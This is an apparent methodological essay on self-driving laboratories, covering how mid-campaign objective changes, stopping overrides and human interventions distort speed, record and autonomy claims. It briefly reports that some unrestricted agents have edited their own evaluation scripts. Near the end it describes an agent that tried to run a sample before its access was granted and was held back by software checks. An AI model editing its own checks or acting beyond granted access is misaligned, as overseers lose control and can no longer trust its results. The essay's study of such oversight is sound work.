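If a tube absorbs 73% of the energy it could absorb, that result holds no matter how often the team changed its objective during the search. The history of the search does matter for the other claims, because they describe the search or compare the tube with things the campaign never made.

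The Boston record for energy absorption is based on a measure that engineers had already applied to other materials, so Snapp and colleagues could compare their tubes with a plastic foam at 68.1% and balsa wood at 71.8%. If a team invents a measure halfway through a campaign and calculates it only for its own samples, its best sample is automatically the record because there are no outside results to compare it with.

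### Acceleration and enhancement factors

Researchers usually express speed as an acceleration factor. This is the number of experiments a baseline method needs to reach a score $y$, divided by the number the campaign needed:

$$\mathrm{AF}(y)=\frac{n_{\text{baseline}}(y)}{n_{\text{campaign}}(y)}$$

The enhancement factor compares scores instead. It divides the campaign's best score after $n$ experiments by the baseline's best score after the same number:

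$$\mathrm{EF}(n)=\frac{y^*_{\text{campaign}}(n)}{y^*_{\text{baseline}}(n)}$$

If a guided search reaches a yield of 60% in 20 experiments and random search takes 100, the acceleration factor at 60% is 5. If random search has reached 50% after 20 experiments, the enhancement factor at that point is 1.2.

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 111 studies in *Benchmarking self-driving labs* and found that only about 40% had tried to benchmark performance. The reported acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tended to be higher in searches with more variables. The review's conclusion describes the median as six times faster than random sampling, but the factors also include comparisons with grids, human experts and other algorithms. The comparisons with random search alone have a median of 5. Most of the 33 factors come from simulated campaigns on recorded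 data, and only seven come from physical experiments on both sides of the comparison.

Enhancement factors were mostly between 1 and 2 when researchers compared the property itself. They reached 23 when researchers compared the number of good designs each search had found, which is a different quantity under the same name. The advantage over random search was greatest at about 10 to 20 experiments per design variable and then shrank as random search caught up.

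A revision can change the enhancement factor without changing any ranking. If the new objective subtracts 20 points from every score, the best scores in the example fall from 60 and 50 to 40 and 30. The enhancement factor rises from 1.2 to 1.33, while the acceleration factor stays at 5. This is one reason Adesiji and colleagues consider the acceleration factor more useful for comparing algorithms. A utility learned from a judge's comparisons has no natural zero, so an enhancement factor calculated from it is meaningless.

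The acceleration factor depends heavily on the target. For an earlier Boston campaign on printed structures, the review lists a factor of 18 if the target is the best result from a grid of designs, and about 56 if it is the best result the guided search reached within a time budget.

For random search, the effect of the target is easy to calculate. If a share $p$ of all designs meets the target, half of all random searches will have found one after

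$$n=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-p)}$$

experiments. A target that one design in 260 meets takes 180 experiments. If one design in 100 meets it, 69 are enough.

### Which experiments count

Suppose a team revises its objective after experiment 40 and reaches its target at experiment 70. Random search would need 180 experiments to reach the same target under the revised objective.

| Experiments the team counts | Acceleration factor |
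|---|---|
| All 70 | 180 / 70 = 2.6 |
| Only the 30 after the revision | 180 / 30 = 6.0 |

The campaign's acceleration factor is 2.6. The larger figure leaves out 40 experiments, even though the team learned from them what was wrong with the old objective and trained the surrogate model on their rescored outcomes.

The figure of 6.0 measures only how much faster guided search is than random search once both have those 40 outcomes. Random search makes no use of earlier results, so after 40 unsuccessful experiments it would still need about 180 more. A standard optimization method used as the baseline would learn from the same 40 rescored outcomes and might need only 60 more experiments, which would reduce the factor to 2.0.

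A fair baseline therefore receives whatever the campaign had during the experiments that count:

- the revised objective
- the rescored outcomes, if the team counts only later experiments
- any narrowing of the design range and any repairs to the equipment.

A baseline that uses the revised objective from its first experiment has an advantage, because nobody had to discover that the original objective was faulty. This can make a learning baseline look better than it would have been in practice, but it doesn't affect random search, which tries the same designs under any objective.

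The comparison with random search is misleading if the revision also makes the target easier. If one design in 260 met the old target and one in 100 meets the new one, random search needs 69 experiments instead of 180, and the factor for the whole 70-experiment campaign is 1.0. A team that still divides 180 by 70 is crediting the algorithm with a gain that came from the easier target.

The counting problem also arises without a revision. One of the higher factors in the review, 37.5, comes from Smart Dope, a laboratory that makes quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals). It first ran 150 experiments spread evenly over nine settings and trained its model on the results. Four guided experiments then beat the best of the 150, which gives a factor of 150 / 4. If the training experiments also count, the factor is 150 / 154, or about 1.

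Nearly half of the Boston experiments gave no valid data, so counting only the valid ones would nearly double any acceleration factor unless the team also excluded the baseline's failed runs.

### The highest reading is partly luck

Every measurement contains some random error, and the highest of many readings usually contains an upward one. The Boston campaign's best tube, a design called Palm, measured 75.2% once, but further copies averaged 73.1 ± 0.9%. If 0.9 is the standard deviation, the 75.2% reading was about 2.3 standard deviations above that average.

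A single copy of Palm would read that high only about one time in 100. But the campaign tested many good tubes and picked Palm because its reading was high. The table shows how far the highest reading would exceed the true value if several designs were equally good and had the same spread as Palm.

| Equally good designs, each measured once | Average excess of the highest reading |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 points |
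| 10 | 1.4 points |
| 60 | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 2.9 points |

Sixty near-equal tubes would be enough to explain the whole gap.

The record still holds, because another design, Willow, averaged 73.3 ± 0.9% over 15 copies (a standard error of about 0.2 points), clearly above balsa's 71.8%. But the margin is 1.5 points instead of the 3.4 calculated from the best single reading, 75.2%. Snapp and colleagues report both the record and the repeats in their article, but only the 75.2% in the abstract. The margin would also change if balsa's figure were itself the best of several readings.

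Revising the objective gives a team another chance to select a sample that scored well by luck. When the team rescores 40 outcomes and names a new best sample, it again picks the highest of 40 readings, this time under a rule it wrote after seeing them. The new score may also be higher because of how it is defined. The Boston team's revised measure uses each tube's efficiency at its best threshold, which can never be lower than its efficiency at a fixed threshold. A chart that switched from the old measure to the new one at the revision would jump even if the tubes had stayed the same. The team avoided this by plotting the new measure throughout.

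Lucky readings also inflate acceleration factors. If the target is the campaign's own highest reading, the baseline needs either a better design or similar luck to match it. The average of the confirmation runs is a fairer target.

When a campaign uses a judge's preferences, the utility curves are fitted to the answers the judge gave during the campaign, so confirming the final design requires new comparisons that were not used in the fit.

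### Choosing the objective after looking

Suppose a team tests whether an additive improves a recipe and measures yield, purity, colour, stability and reaction time. The additive does nothing, and the errors in the five measures are independent. The team tests each measure at the 5% level, so the additive has a 5% chance of passing each test. The chance that it fails all five is $0.95^5 = 0.77$, which leaves a 23% chance of at least one false success. If the team then adopts the successful measure as its objective, readers will see one test at the 5% level and won't know about the other four.

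The risk is smaller when the measures are related, because they tend to pass or fail together. A team can also bring the total risk back to 4.9% by testing each of the five at 1%, but this makes real effects harder to detect.

A test can be unreliable even if it is the only one a team runs. A team may notice that its latest samples are unusually clear, add clarity to the objective and test for it on those samples. If the samples had been unusually smooth, it would have added smoothness and tested for that instead. The test is unreliable because the team used the same samples to choose what to test.

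Testing the chosen measure on new data solves this problem. If the team settles on clarity after the first 40 experiments and tests it only on new samples, the risk of a false success is 5%, no matter how many measures it considered.

The reason for the revision also matters. A team that rejects saturated readings can point to the fault in the raw signal, and would presumably have made the same correction whichever sample it affected. A revision is more suspect when it adds a measure on which the team's current best sample excels.

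The measure of success can also change after the experiments have ended. In *La Agente Óptima*, an AI agent ran a flow reactor to optimise a reaction that attaches a fluorine-containing group to a molecule. Its initial objectives were a high yield and sparing use of reagents and light. After 20 valid experiments, the operator narrowed the goal to yield alone, and the campaign ended three experiments later. The paper compares this campaign with a human-directed one on the same platform.

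| | Agent | Human-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 23 | 50 |
| Best yield | 58.8% | 70.9% |
| Best yield for the same spending on consumables | 58.8% | 63.9% |
| Experiments with no yield | 2 | 27 |

The human-directed campaign did better on the objective the operator had chosen. The agent's campaign cost 13% less overall, mainly because it was shorter, and its best conditions used less reagent. The article reports all of this, but its abstract mentions the savings and leaves out the human-directed campaign's higher yield.

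### Why a jump does not show its cause

In the Boston campaign, the running best rose after each of the three interventions the team highlights. We would expect this pattern if the interventions worked, but it can also arise in other ways.

A running best never falls, and it often rises without any intervention. In a random search, the chance that the next $m$ experiments beat the best of the first $n$ is $m/(n+m)$. After 40 experiments, another 30 have a 43% chance of setting a new record even if nothing changes. Teams also tend to intervene when progress has stalled, so the next gain will follow an intervention whether or not the intervention caused it.

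Other changes may be responsible as well. The Boston team also added twisted shapes and new materials during the campaign and used several acquisition functions. Without a parallel campaign, nobody can say how much each change contributed.

The flow-chemistry campaign provides somewhat better evidence. The best yield before the revision was 48.5%, and the first experiment after it, the 21st, gave 58.8%. A random search would set a record on its 21st experiment only about 5% of the time. The revision could also plausibly have caused the gain, because the search no longer had to save reagents and the new conditions did score lower on resource use. But a guided search sets records more often than a random one, and might have found a similar recipe without the change.

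To test the cause directly, the team would split the campaign into two arms at the revision, both starting with the same 40 outcomes. One arm would continue with the old objective and the other with the new one. The team would then compare each arm's best sample after the same number of experiments.

Comparing the two arms on the new score will usually favor the arm that tries to raise it. That result shows that the revision redirected the search, but not that the revision was a good idea. A blind inspection of the best samples from both arms, or a test of those samples in the product's intended use, would be more informative.

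A parallel arm doubles the number of experiments after the revision. A single pair of arms is also weak evidence, because campaigns with the same settings can have very different results. For example, two of the nine guided printing campaigns described earlier stalled while the others succeeded.

Replaying the campaign in software takes far less time than rerunning it in the laboratory. The team fits a model to all the campaign's outcomes, then uses it in place of the laboratory to simulate a hundred campaigns with the revision and a hundred without. But most of the later outcomes come from regions that the revised objective favoured, so the model has little data on what the unrevised search would have found elsewhere.

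### Data that the search chose

A guided search takes more measurements where results look good, which distorts simple averages. Suppose two recipes both have a true yield of 60%, and each reading has a standard deviation of 5 points. The laboratory measures both once and repeats only the one with the higher reading. On average, the higher first reading is 62.8% and the lower is 57.2%. The repeat averages 60%, which brings the repeated recipe's mean down to 61.4%, while the other's stays at 57.2%. The two means therefore differ by 4.2 points on average, although the true yields are equal.

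This affects a surrogate model less because the model allows for errors in the readings and uses all of them together. If its assumptions are correct, it doesn't matter why the algorithm picked each design. Ordinary averages, correlations and significance tests don't have this protection.

Regions that the search avoided are a harder problem. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* that accuracy at the measured points can't validate the rule that selected them, because errors in unvisited regions go unseen. They recommend keeping some exploratory and held-out measurements to test the rule.

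Good low-density tubes found after the Boston team narrowed its search can't count as independent support for its rule that efficient tubes have a low density, because the team then tested few designs outside the favoured range. A separate, physical argument against dense tubes is that they pack solid earlier. A few random designs from outside the range would test the rule more directly.

### Changing when to stop

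*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that testing repeatedly until the desired result appears produces too many false positives under conventional analyses. If a team tests a useless additive at the 5% level after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 14%, rising to about 19% with ten batches. Bayesian methods handle stopping more naturally, but they still require the team to specify a model and a utility function, and revising the objective changes the utility function partway through the campaign.

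People also change the stopping point without any formal test. In another part of *La Agente Óptima*, the agent searched 364 phosphine ligands (molecules that attach to a metal catalyst) for a good compromise between four calculated properties. After 28 evaluations, it recommended ten more and proposed stopping when an evaluation improved the overall score by less than about 1% and no new ligand came close to the target properties. The operator overrode the recommendation and ordered 20 more.

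The overall score was the hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible trade-offs the best candidates cover. The extra 20 evaluations contributed only about 7% of the hypervolume, although they accounted for most of the late growth in the number of ligands offering a useful trade-off. The agent had predicted diminishing returns, and that part of its advice was right.

The override did not make the claims about individual ligands less reliable. Each evaluation was a quantum-chemical calculation, not a physical experiment, so a longer search couldn't make a ligand look good through measurement noise. The override does affect claims about efficiency, because the total of 48 evaluations reflects the operator's decision. The run also doesn't test the agent's stopping rule, since nobody followed it.

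The plotted curve has a similar weakness because the agent scaled the hypervolume to the range of values in the complete record. Extending the search can therefore change the values shown for its early stages. A team that wants to compare stopping points should fix the scale before the search starts.

An override could do more damage with physical measurements. An operator who extends the search until one reading passes the target will often stop on a lucky reading. Confirmation runs correct the estimate for that sample, but not the number of experiments that the team reports as necessary.

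### What clinical trials do about it

Medical researchers have dealt with changed objectives for decades. Before a clinical trial starts, its protocol names a primary endpoint, the main measure used to judge whether the treatment worked. Under the international guideline ICH E9 (1998), changing the primary endpoint is almost always unacceptable once the researchers know which patients received which treatment, because the resulting bias is hard to assess. Under the CONSORT reporting guidelines, authors should disclose and explain any change to a trial's outcomes made after it began. US Food and Drug Administration guidance (2019) allows researchers to choose an endpoint based on interim results if the protocol contains the rule for choosing and the analysis accounts for the choice.

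Laboratories can copy the emphasis on what researchers know when they change the objective. Suppose a team runs a guided campaign and a random one side by side, and someone removes the labels showing each sample's campaign before the team revises the objective. The team can still use the samples to spot a loophole in the objective, but it can't choose a revision on the grounds that it favours the algorithm. This works less well late in a campaign, when the guided samples may be recognisable by their quality.

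Claims about a method should be tested the way clinical trials test treatments. In a comparison of guided and random search, each campaign counts as one patient, and the team should fix the objective, target and budget in advance. A comparison of three guided campaigns with one random campaign is therefore a very small trial, with only four patients.

The analogy fails in an important respect when the claim is about a material. In most trials, the endpoint affects the analysis but not the treatment, so researchers who change it can still analyse the same patients under the original one. In a self-driving laboratory, the objective also determines which experiments are run. After a revision, the search no longer optimises for the old score, so the later data can't show what the search would have achieved under the old objective.

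Repeating an experiment is also much easier than repeating a clinical trial, which can take years and put more patients at risk. The Boston laboratory typically made about 50 tubes a day. Regulators accept that a strict rule will sometimes waste a trial, because approving a useless drug harms patients. But a chemist who keeps a faulty objective to preserve the statistics uses the remaining budget to make tar, without protecting anyone. It makes more sense to allow the revision and apply the strict rule only to the confirmation runs.

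### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Claims it helps with | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dated log of revisions | All, since readers can check the order of events | A few minutes per change |
| Results under both objectives | Speed, best of its kind | Storing the raw outcomes |
| Separate curves before and after | Speed | Very little |
| Frozen objective and confirmation runs | Properties, best of its kind | Often 6 to 17 copies of each finalist |
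| Rules for revision fixed in advance | Speed, cause | Planning time and some freedom |
| Parallel unrevised arm | Cause | Twice the experiments after the revision |

A log of objective revisions needs credible dates. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a study of language models, recorded a cryptographic hash of each plan before collecting data. A hash is a short code that changes if the document is edited, so it can prove that the text is unchanged but not when it was written. The paper acknowledges that the dates in its version history come from the author's own computer. A laboratory can get an independent date for each revision by depositing it with an outside archive that timestamps it.

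*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), a study of AI agents, shows how a plan can change openly. The researchers froze each amendment before the runs it governed and listed their departures from the plan. In one minor departure, they recorded a setting before the test in a results file instead of the document where it belonged. They also decided in advance which results would make them withdraw their main claim. A laboratory could likewise agree in advance to drop its claim that guided search is faster if the search fails to beat the baseline in two of three campaigns.

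If the same sample is best under both the old and new objectives, readers hardly need to worry about the revision. If it is best only under the new one, they have to judge whether the team had good reasons for the change. This comparison is of little use for judging search speed under the old objective after the revision, because the search was no longer optimizing for it.

A chart should mark the revision and never join old scores to new ones in a single curve. One panel can show the new score for all experiments, and a second can show the old score up to the revision. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* counts evidence that the problem needs a different representation as a reason to stop a research programme. A team that treats a revised objective as such a reason would report two linked campaigns, with 40 and 30 experiments in the invented case, and also state the total of 70.

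The number of copies of each design needed for confirmation runs depends on the difference the team wants to detect. If two designs truly differ by twice the standard deviation of repeat measurements, six copies of each give at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 17 copies of each. Palm and Willow differ by only 0.2 points, and the team would need more than 300 copies of each to establish which is better, so calling them equal is more sensible.

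The team should set aside these runs at the start, because a budget is hard to protect once the search is going well. It should also freeze the objective and the list of finalists before making the copies. Software can help enforce this. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), a person approves the objective, the candidate samples, the metric, the instrument's measurement method and the maximum number of injections. The software then checks every later submission against these terms, so the agent can't change them along the way. If a laboratory required a new approval for each revision, it would also have a record of when the objective changed.

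Snapp and colleagues object to fixing the rules for human intervention in advance. They accept that a predetermined process would have been useful for benchmarking, but argue that its rigidity would have kept people from responding creatively to unexpected problems. The phosphine search supports their concern. Its four-part objective was clear and stable, but the operator had set the threshold for one part, a penalty for bulky ligands, so high beforehand that it affected only one of the 48 ligands evaluated.

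A team can decide in advance when and on what grounds it may revise the objective, without specifying the revision itself. For example, it could agree to review the objective after experiments 40 and 80, to revise it only for a fault that two people can identify in the raw data, and to reserve the last 20 experiments for confirmation. This allows repairs that nobody foresaw, and it limits the opportunities to choose a flattering objective to a number that readers can count. An urgent fault, such as a detector that saturates at experiment 45, would justify an exception, which the team would report.

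### Whether replication is enough

Many experimentalists would find most of these precautions excessive. They would argue that discovery is exploratory and that replication protects it, not control of error rates during the search, because a false lead will fail when someone makes the same design again. On this view, if 15 fresh copies of a tube absorb 73% of the possible energy, nobody needs to know how many objectives the team tried along the way.

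This argument is largely right for claims about a sample's properties. Replicating after the search is also efficient, because strict error control during the search would slow down every experiment, while replication takes effort only for the few samples that matter. A laboratory that only wants a better tube can revise its objective freely and put its remaining effort into confirmation runs.

Replication has to test the disputed part of the claim, however. The charred reaction would give the same false yield every time, because the fault lies in the measurement. Berkeley's A-Lab had a real dispute of this kind, although not over a revised objective. Xu and colleagues recount in their 2026 review that critics questioned the automated reading of the laboratory's X-ray patterns. The published correction upheld 36 of the 40 reported successes, left four inconclusive and narrowed the claim of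 novelty to materials new to the system that predicted them. A different kind of measurement could have settled the argument, but making the powders again and reading the patterns with the same software would not have.

Testing copies of the winning sample also doesn't evaluate the search method. Fifteen Willow tubes can show how well Willow works, but not whether another search would have found it in half the time or whether the revision at experiment 4,829 helped. A laboratory would have to repeat the campaign to replicate claims about the method's speed or the revision's effect. Hardly anyone will repeat 25,000 experiments, so those claims have to be tested on smaller problems or left out.

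## Whether the campaign can still be called autonomous

Many papers describe a self-driving laboratory's campaign as autonomous. A team that changed its objective partway through has to decide whether it can still use the word, which researchers apply to at least four different claims:

- Nobody touches the equipment.
- Nobody chooses the next experiment.
- The equipment never waits for a person.
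- Nobody has a say over the goal.

A campaign can satisfy one of these and fail another. Xu and colleagues point out in their 2026 review that a liquid-handling robot can run a script while a person selects every experiment, and a Bayesian optimizer can select every experiment while a person carries them out. The table lists some common human actions and the claims they contradict.

| What people do | Touch the equipment | Choose the next experiment | Make the loop wait | Have a say over the goal |
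|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a clogged nozzle | Yes | No | Usually | No |
| Replace a proposed design with their own | No | Yes | Often | No |
| Rank every batch of samples | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rewrite the objective | No | No | Only while they rescore the data | Yes |
| Correct a quality label the next day | No | No | No | No |

An objective revision mainly contradicts the last claim. Ordinary campaigns don't satisfy that claim either, because people write the first objective. After a revision, though, people have also used the campaign's own results to decide what it should look for.

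Revising the objective can also be an indirect way of choosing experiments. A chemist who wants the next few runs to be at 65 °C could order them herself, or she could steer the algorithm toward them by adding a penalty for temperatures far from 65 °C. Because that penalty scores the settings themselves, she may already have made most of the choice. If the revised objective scored an outcome such as purity, the algorithm would still have to find out which designs do well.

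Correcting a quality label affects which results the surrogate model learns from, but it contradicts none of the four claims. A team that reports only on those claims would therefore leave out some human influence.

### In the loop or on it

Snapp and Brown argue that people can adjust a campaign "without being in the loop". The operator watches the results and changes a setting when necessary, while the experiments continue. They write that in most campaigns published by 2023, people did little after setup except restock materials. They consider this reasonable for a campaign of a few days but increasingly unrealistic for one that lasts weeks or months.

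The operator's role has an established name. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) distinguishes human-in-the-loop systems, where the user takes part in each cycle, from human-on-the-loop systems, where the user supervises without intervening in every action.

This distinction describes when people act, not how much they influence the result. A judge who ranks every batch is in the loop, but a single answer usually shifts the model only slightly. A team that rewrites the objective is on the loop and can redirect every later experiment. Snapp and Brown's article is a guide to using that influence, but a reader could easily take "not in the loop" to mean "not very involved".

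Kristiadi and colleagues want human input to be "minimal or at least non-blocking", so that the loop never stops for an answer. They think methods that wait for an expert in every round go against the spirit of self-driving laboratories. Their best argument is that these laboratories speed up research partly by needing fewer experiments and partly by needing less human work, and a loop that waits for people loses much of the second advantage. In the Liverpool catalyst study, according to *La Agente Óptima*, human reasoning took 34.7 person-hours over 160 experiments, or 13 minutes per experiment, while the language model needed about an hour in total. An expert who works 40 hours a week is also away for 76% of the week.

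But a campaign can still meet this standard if its goal is revised, because one revision takes little input and need not hold up the experiments for long. Kristiadi and colleagues' method lets the expert influence the goal, because the search optimizes for both the expert's preference and the measured score. An expert who answers a few questions during a lunch break can change the goal without delaying the search.

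Another option is to call the campaign a partnership rather than autonomous, as Snapp and colleagues do in the title of their article on the Boston campaign. They argue that algorithms are better than experts at searching a space with many variables, while people are better at dealing with unexpected problems. A team that openly describes its campaign this way doesn't have to play down its own contribution. But "partnership" is vague enough to also describe a campaign in which people picked half the experiments by hand.

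The first and third positions are compatible, and in fact Snapp and Brown are both co-authors of the Boston article. That article credits the steady pace of the work to having the human "out of the loop" but describes the whole campaign as a collaboration. So the loop was autonomous but the campaign as a whole was not, which is a sensible way to describe most campaigns with a revised objective, provided the team also says what people did.

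### Scales of autonomy

Researchers have also adapted the levels of autonomy used for self-driving cars, but the published scales don't settle the question because they put similar laboratories at different levels. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) places the Boston system and Berkeley's A-Lab at level IV of five, where design, execution and analysis proceed with minimal human intervention. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) places the A-Lab at level 5 and describes its scientific loop as entirely independent of human supervision, although a graduate student gets an alert when a rack jams. *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* (2022) calls self-driving laboratories level 3 systems. At level 4 on its scale, robots carry out the protocols and software does the routine analysis, while people only set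 goals and plans.

That level 4 comes closest to allowing for a revised objective, since people are expected to set goals at that level. But it doesn't distinguish between a goal set before the first experiment and a new one set after the fortieth, although the statistical consequences are very different.

Other scales count a change of direction as a sign of autonomy if the software makes it. In *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a level 4 system selects and runs experiments within a predefined safe domain, and a level 5 system can also reformulate its plans. The top level in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* is for systems that identify important scientific problems themselves, while systems one level down work within a broad domain defined by people. On such scales, a campaign could rate higher if software, rather than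 a chemist, wrote the new objective. A higher rating would be a poor reason to leave the decision to software, because some agents with few restrictions have edited their own evaluation scripts.

A higher level of autonomy isn't always better. The levels in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describe how much people intervene, not how good the science is, and the paper recommends reporting reliability and risk separately. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* considers level 5 an unacceptable risk at large facilities shared by many users, because failures are expensive and every user's experiment is different. It favours levels 3 and 4, with the researcher as an "experimental architect".

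*What is an intelligent system?* suggests that a system that works unaided in very diverse conditions is more autonomous than one that needs a highly controlled environment. By that reasoning, a two-year campaign with a dozen interventions may show more autonomy than a weekend campaign with none.

### The Boston campaign, claim by claim

The Boston system ran experiments about 60% of the time. At its usual pace of about 50 a day, 25,387 experiments would take 508 days of running time, or 846 days in all, which roughly matches the two years that Snapp and Brown report.

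The 60% measures reliability more than autonomy. Equipment can stand idle because a printer has broken, the team is installing an upgrade, or the loop is waiting for someone to make a decision.

The daily pace better explains why the team kept people out of routine decisions. Spending five minutes approving each experiment would have taken more than 2,100 hours, about a year of full-time work, and approvals outside working hours would have needed a night shift.

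| Claim | What happened in Boston | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the equipment | A robot arm moved the parts, but the team changed the mix of filaments in the printers | Mostly |
| Nobody chooses the next experiment | People rarely selected individual experiments, but they changed the range of designs, the materials and the acquisition function | Mostly |
| The equipment never waits for a person | The system selected, ran and analysed experiments without waiting for approval | Yes, for routine decisions |
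| Nobody has a say over the goal | The team replaced the score at experiment 4,829 | No |

People also checked the data by hand. When a part was too badly formed to test, the software marked the design as unprintable so that the algorithm would avoid it and similar ones. Parts with almost no structure could still be tested, but they scored poorly. The team confirmed both kinds of result some time after the experiment. Checking afterwards didn't slow the loop, but overturning a label could have changed where the algorithm searched next.

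Snapp and colleagues write that large jumps in performance typically came either from serendipity, when the algorithm happened to pick a good region, or from a human intervention. Between the change of objective and the record, the best efficiency rose from 45% to 75.2%. The increases the article links to its three highlighted interventions add up to 22.6 of those 30.2 percentage points, or about three-quarters. Some of those gains might have come without the interventions, but it would be misleading to say that the laboratory found its best structure on its own.

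The campaign does well by the standard of Kristiadi and colleagues, because the human input was small compared with 25,000 experiments and mostly didn't block the loop. That standard is useful for designing a laboratory that keeps running overnight, but much less useful for determining whose idea the winning tube was.

### What to record about each intervention

A team can avoid most of this argument by publishing a list of its interventions. Xu and colleagues recommend assessing the whole connected system, including human decisions, so that a platform's label doesn't obscure who was responsible for the objective. Changes of objective belong in the same record as the experiments, because nobody can explain why the algorithm selected a given experiment without knowing which score it was maximizing.

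*MatHarness* (Fei, Li et al., 2026) provides a useful set of categories. MatHarness is software in which language-model agents carry out computational materials research, from the first idea to the manuscript. In its test project, the agents calculated how molecules on a copper catalyst draw zinc atoms towards the surface or drive them away. People could not edit files directly, and the software logged everything they did to steer the project. The laboratory examples in the table are invented.

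| Category | Example from a laboratory | Number in the MatHarness test |
|---|---|---|
| Initial specification | The team asks for the highest yield | 1 |
| Domain clarification | A chemist explains that the pure product is orange | 0 |
| Local correction | Someone repairs a script that misreads tar | 3 |
| Goal steering | The team adds a purity requirement | 2 |
| Method constraint | The team rules out a solvent | 1 |
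| Escalation or approval | A person decides whether a doubtful result counts | 9 |
| Termination decision | The team ends the campaign early | 0 |

To judge whether a change was justified, readers need to know when it was made, who was involved, the reason for it and what results those people had already seen, as well as its category. Here is a record for a hypothetical revision of the yield objective.

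| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 May, 09:40, after experiment 40; no new experiments for two hours |
| Type | Goal steering, to close a loophole |
| Proposed by | Chemist A |
| Approved by | Project leader B |
| Reason | Sample 37 has a yield of 90%, but its product contains too much catalyst to use |
| Results seen beforehand | All 40 yields; catalyst levels in samples 31, 37 and 38 only |
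| Old score | Yield |
| New score | Yield, or zero if the product contains more than 1% catalyst |
| Rejected draft | A limit of 5%, which sample 37 would have passed |
| Effect on stored results | All 40 samples rescored; best score falls from 90 (sample 37) to 66 (sample 22) |

The entry for results seen beforehand is easy to leave out, even though it is hard to reconstruct later. In this example, it shows that nobody knew the catalyst level of sample 22 when the team chose the 1% limit, so they can't have set the limit to make that sample the winner.

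The record has separate entries for who or what proposed the change and who approved it, because software can now propose changes. Fei and colleagues describe one change of goal in two ways. In their account of the research, MatHarness changed the goal after its calculations suggested that the effect depended on which face of the crystal the molecules were on. In their list of interventions, they call the same change human goal steering. Both descriptions may be accurate if the software proposed the change and a person accepted it, but a reader can't tell how much the person contributed.

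*La Agente Óptima* describes a similar case more clearly. Its agent was looking for an ethanol-detergent mixture whose droplets would meet a surface at 65°. The campaign script recorded every failed measurement as 180°, a very bad score, which drove the search away from a promising region. The agent spotted the problem and proposed treating failures as missing data, and the operator approved. A log would list the agent as the proposer and the operator as the approver.

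The same campaign shows why a team should log the faults it finds as well as the changes it makes. The experimentalist had traced two of the failed measurements to a slightly shifted backlight, but nobody told the agent during the campaign. Both failures were close to the best results so far, and both went into the model as 180°. A list of interventions would omit the backlight fault because nobody intervened.

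### Why the total misleads

The MatHarness project had 16 human interventions and 13,679 tool calls by the software. Fei and colleagues warn against quoting the 16 alone, because that total mixes one-time repairs with work that people would have to do in every project. They count the local corrections and the method constraint as one-time repairs, since the software turned each into a reusable rule and the problem did not return. That leaves 12 recurring interventions, which they consider the better measure of autonomy.

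This is a reasonable way to estimate labour, although we can't tell from one project whether the repairs will hold in the next, but it is a poor measure of human influence on the findings. One of the four "one-time" interventions was a rule that excluded any calculated shift larger than 0.5 electronvolts, on the grounds that the surface had probably rearranged. The rule removed eight of 25 results, and the main conclusions rest on the other 17. It took a person very little time, but it may have affected the findings more than most of the approvals did.

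The total also depends on how the team classifies each action. Fei and colleagues count two changes of goal, but someone else could reasonably count three, because one of the nine approvals extended the project from copper-rich alloys to zinc-rich ones.

Counting messages is no better as a measure of autonomy. The operator of the flow-chemistry campaign in *La Agente Óptima* sent 69 messages over five days, compared with 11 in less than three hours in the droplet campaign, which is a far higher hourly rate. In the flow-chemistry campaign, a request to investigate a yield of zero and a request to narrow the goal to yield alone each count as one message, but only the second changed the objective of the search.

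Suppose two campaigns each run 100 experiments. In the first, a judge ranks three samples after every experiment, while in the second, the team changes the objective once. The first campaign has 100 interventions and the second has one. The first also waits for a person far more often.

The human judge's role is part of the method, and each answer has a limited effect. Another laboratory could repeat the campaign by giving its own judge the same instructions. Rewriting the objective mid-campaign, however, changes the score of every sample, past and future, and wasn't part of the plan. A laboratory repeating a campaign with such a change would have to decide whether to start with the new objective, switch after the same number of experiments, or wait to see whether the same fault appeared. A judge whose taste changes halfway through is still answering individual questions but is also, in effect,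 changing the objective, and the team can't detect this from the log unless it has been repeating questions.

A team can report one item for each claim instead of a total. These items are the hours of hands-on work, the number of experiments people selected, the hours the equipment waited for a decision, and a dated list of changes to the objective. One sentence is enough for the abstract, such as "The system selected and ran all 70 experiments; we changed the objective once, after experiment 40."

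### When people change the limits

The design in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* keeps a language-model agent within limits that a researcher approves beforehand. The researcher must also switch on the agent's access to the instrument and can withdraw it at any time.

The team tested the design on a plate of 28 small reactions for making a dye. People had prepared the plate, and the agent decided which wells to measure and interpreted the results. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher was 8 hours 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. This is good evidence that the equipment didn't have to wait for people.

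The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests. Eleven had little to do with authority: nine involved duplicate requests or a busy instrument, and two were attempts to create a campaign that already existed. In the last, the agent tried to run a sample before the researcher had switched on its access, then posted the request in the project's shared workspace for the researcher to review. These cases show that the checks can stop an agent that acts too early, but they provide little evidence of what happens when an agent tries to exceed its limits. The team did not test the emergency stop during the campaign.

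The researcher, however, changed the limits about 20 minutes after approving the campaign, asking for every well to be measured and raising the maximum from 20 measurements to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign record without passing through the approval step. The paper reports this as a weakness of the design.

Increasing the measurement budget also changed the goal. The original aim was to find the well with the most product using a limited number of measurements. Once the agent had to measure every well, it could still choose the order and the repeats, but it no longer had to decide which wells to skip. The team therefore could not evaluate that decision during the campaign and had to test it afterwards on the recorded data.

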